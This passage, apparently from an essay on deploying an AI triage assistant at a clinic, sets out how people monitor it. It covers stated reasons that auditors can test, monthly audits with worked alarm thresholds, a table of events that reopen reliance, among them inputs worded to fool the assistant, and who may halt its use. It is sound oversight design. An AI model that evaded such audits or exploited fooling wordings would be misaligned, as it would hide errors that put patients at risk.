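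Lumbroso concludes that a reviewer needs reasons she can test, and proposes that every important decision come with a statement of what would have changed it. The assistant could write "Routine: small rash, not spreading. Urgent if it does not fade when pressed." The nurse can then check whether the mother mentioned pressing the rash, and ask her if she didn't. An auditor can add "it doesn't fade when I press it" to the message and see whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, the stated reason was not a reliable guide to how the assistant decides. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his projects and are meant as illustrations, so the proposal still needs a controlled test.

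The clinic can measure its nurses' checking much as it measured the assistant. It could have nurses judge some messages before seeing the labels, and compare the results with their usual reading. It could also slip old urgent messages, wrongly marked "routine", into their queue and count how many they catch. Ordinary work would reveal very little about how well they catch these errors, because only one in every 433 messages marked "routine" is urgent.

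### When an audit should raise the alarm

Once the nurses stop reading most "routine" messages, the clinic needs a regular audit with a fixed rule for reacting to it. Suppose clinicians read a random 600 "routine" verdicts each month. If the error rate is *p*, the expected number of misses is *m* = 600*p*, and the chance of finding fewer than four is approximately

e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6).

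In a normal month, *m* is 1.4 and the chance of fewer than four misses is 95%, so an alarm set at four misses goes off falsely in 5% of normal months. In the epidemic, the error rate is 0.75%, *m* is 4.5, and the chance of fewer than four misses falls to 34%, so the audit has about a two in three chance of catching the rise each month.

| Misses that raise the alarm | False alarm in a normal month | Alarm at exactly the 0.5% limit | Alarm in the epidemic |
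|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 58% | 83% |
| 4 | 5% | 35% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 18% | 47% |

The four-miss rule would fail to detect only 12% of epidemics that continued for two months, but two months is a long time for patients to wait. The daily count of "urgent" labels detects problems much faster, so the audit is most useful for problems that don't change the count.

After an alarm, nurses could read every "routine" message until they have read 3,500, which takes about 12 days. If the alarm was false, they would use 3,500 units and find about eight misses worth 1,600, a net loss of 1,900. Leaving an epidemic undetected for a month is 4,020 units worse than reading everything. A rule that produces a false alarm every year or two is therefore reasonable, as long as the staff don't start ignoring it.

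If the assistant's error rate drifted to exactly 0.5%, the monthly audit would fail to raise the alarm in about two months out of three. The clinic should therefore also add up its results over several months. Six audits with three misses each would never raise the alarm, but together they make 18 misses in 3,600 verdicts, an error rate of exactly 0.5%. An assistant that had not drifted would be expected to make about eight.

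### What reopens the decision and what restores reliance

The audit covers only one way the argument could fail. The clinic can list other such events in advance and, for each, its first response and the evidence it will need before relying on the affected labels again.

| Event | First response | Evidence that restores reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds four or more misses | Nurses read all "routine" messages | At most 10 misses in the next 3,500 verdicts |
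| The number of "urgent" labels rises sharply | The same, while nurses check whether more patients are really ill | A return to normal, or a lower threshold that passes a test |
| The supplier changes the model or its instructions | Keep the old version, or have nurses read | Good results on old messages, then a silent trial |
| A new group of patients or kind of message appears | Nurses read those messages | A separate test on that class |
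| A new drug or guideline changes what is urgent | A fixed rule sends affected messages to nurses | Newly judged messages of that kind |
| Someone finds a wording that fools the assistant | Nurses read any messages it could affect | A defence that survives people trying to get around it |
| The cost of a miss or of a reading changes | Recalculate the error limit | The old test, if its result still meets the new limit |
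| A year passes | Review every residual doubt | A renewed decision by someone with authority |

The table leaves out a single missed emergency, although that is the event most likely to make people demand that the clinic switch the assistant off. The clinic accepted the assistant knowing that it would miss about 20 urgent messages a month, so one more miss is almost no evidence that the error rate has changed. But the missed message may show why the assistant got it wrong. If the patient described a stroke as "feeling clumsy", clinicians should search recent messages the assistant marked routine for similar wording, and have nurses read messages like it until they know how often the assistant gets them wrong. A clinic that could not defend its decision to the family of a missed patient should reconsider the 200 units it assigned to a miss, or add that kind of emergency to its exclusions.

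The clinic should require weaker evidence to stop relying on the system than to start relying on it again. A credible report of a serious fault is enough for nurses to start reading everything, because a needless reading does much less harm than a miss. The evidence needed for them to stop depends on how serious the suspected fault is, and they collect it as they read.

Someone also has to be able to act on the rule. One defeater Barrett and colleagues examine is that managers under pressure to keep a system running may not follow the shutdown procedure, and they suggest having an independent authority oversee that decision. At the clinic, the manager who chose the assistant may be reluctant to admit that it has stopped saving time. The senior nurse on each shift should therefore be able to send all messages back to the nurses without asking the manager. Before the clinic returns to using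 the assistant, a second person should review the new evidence and update the record.
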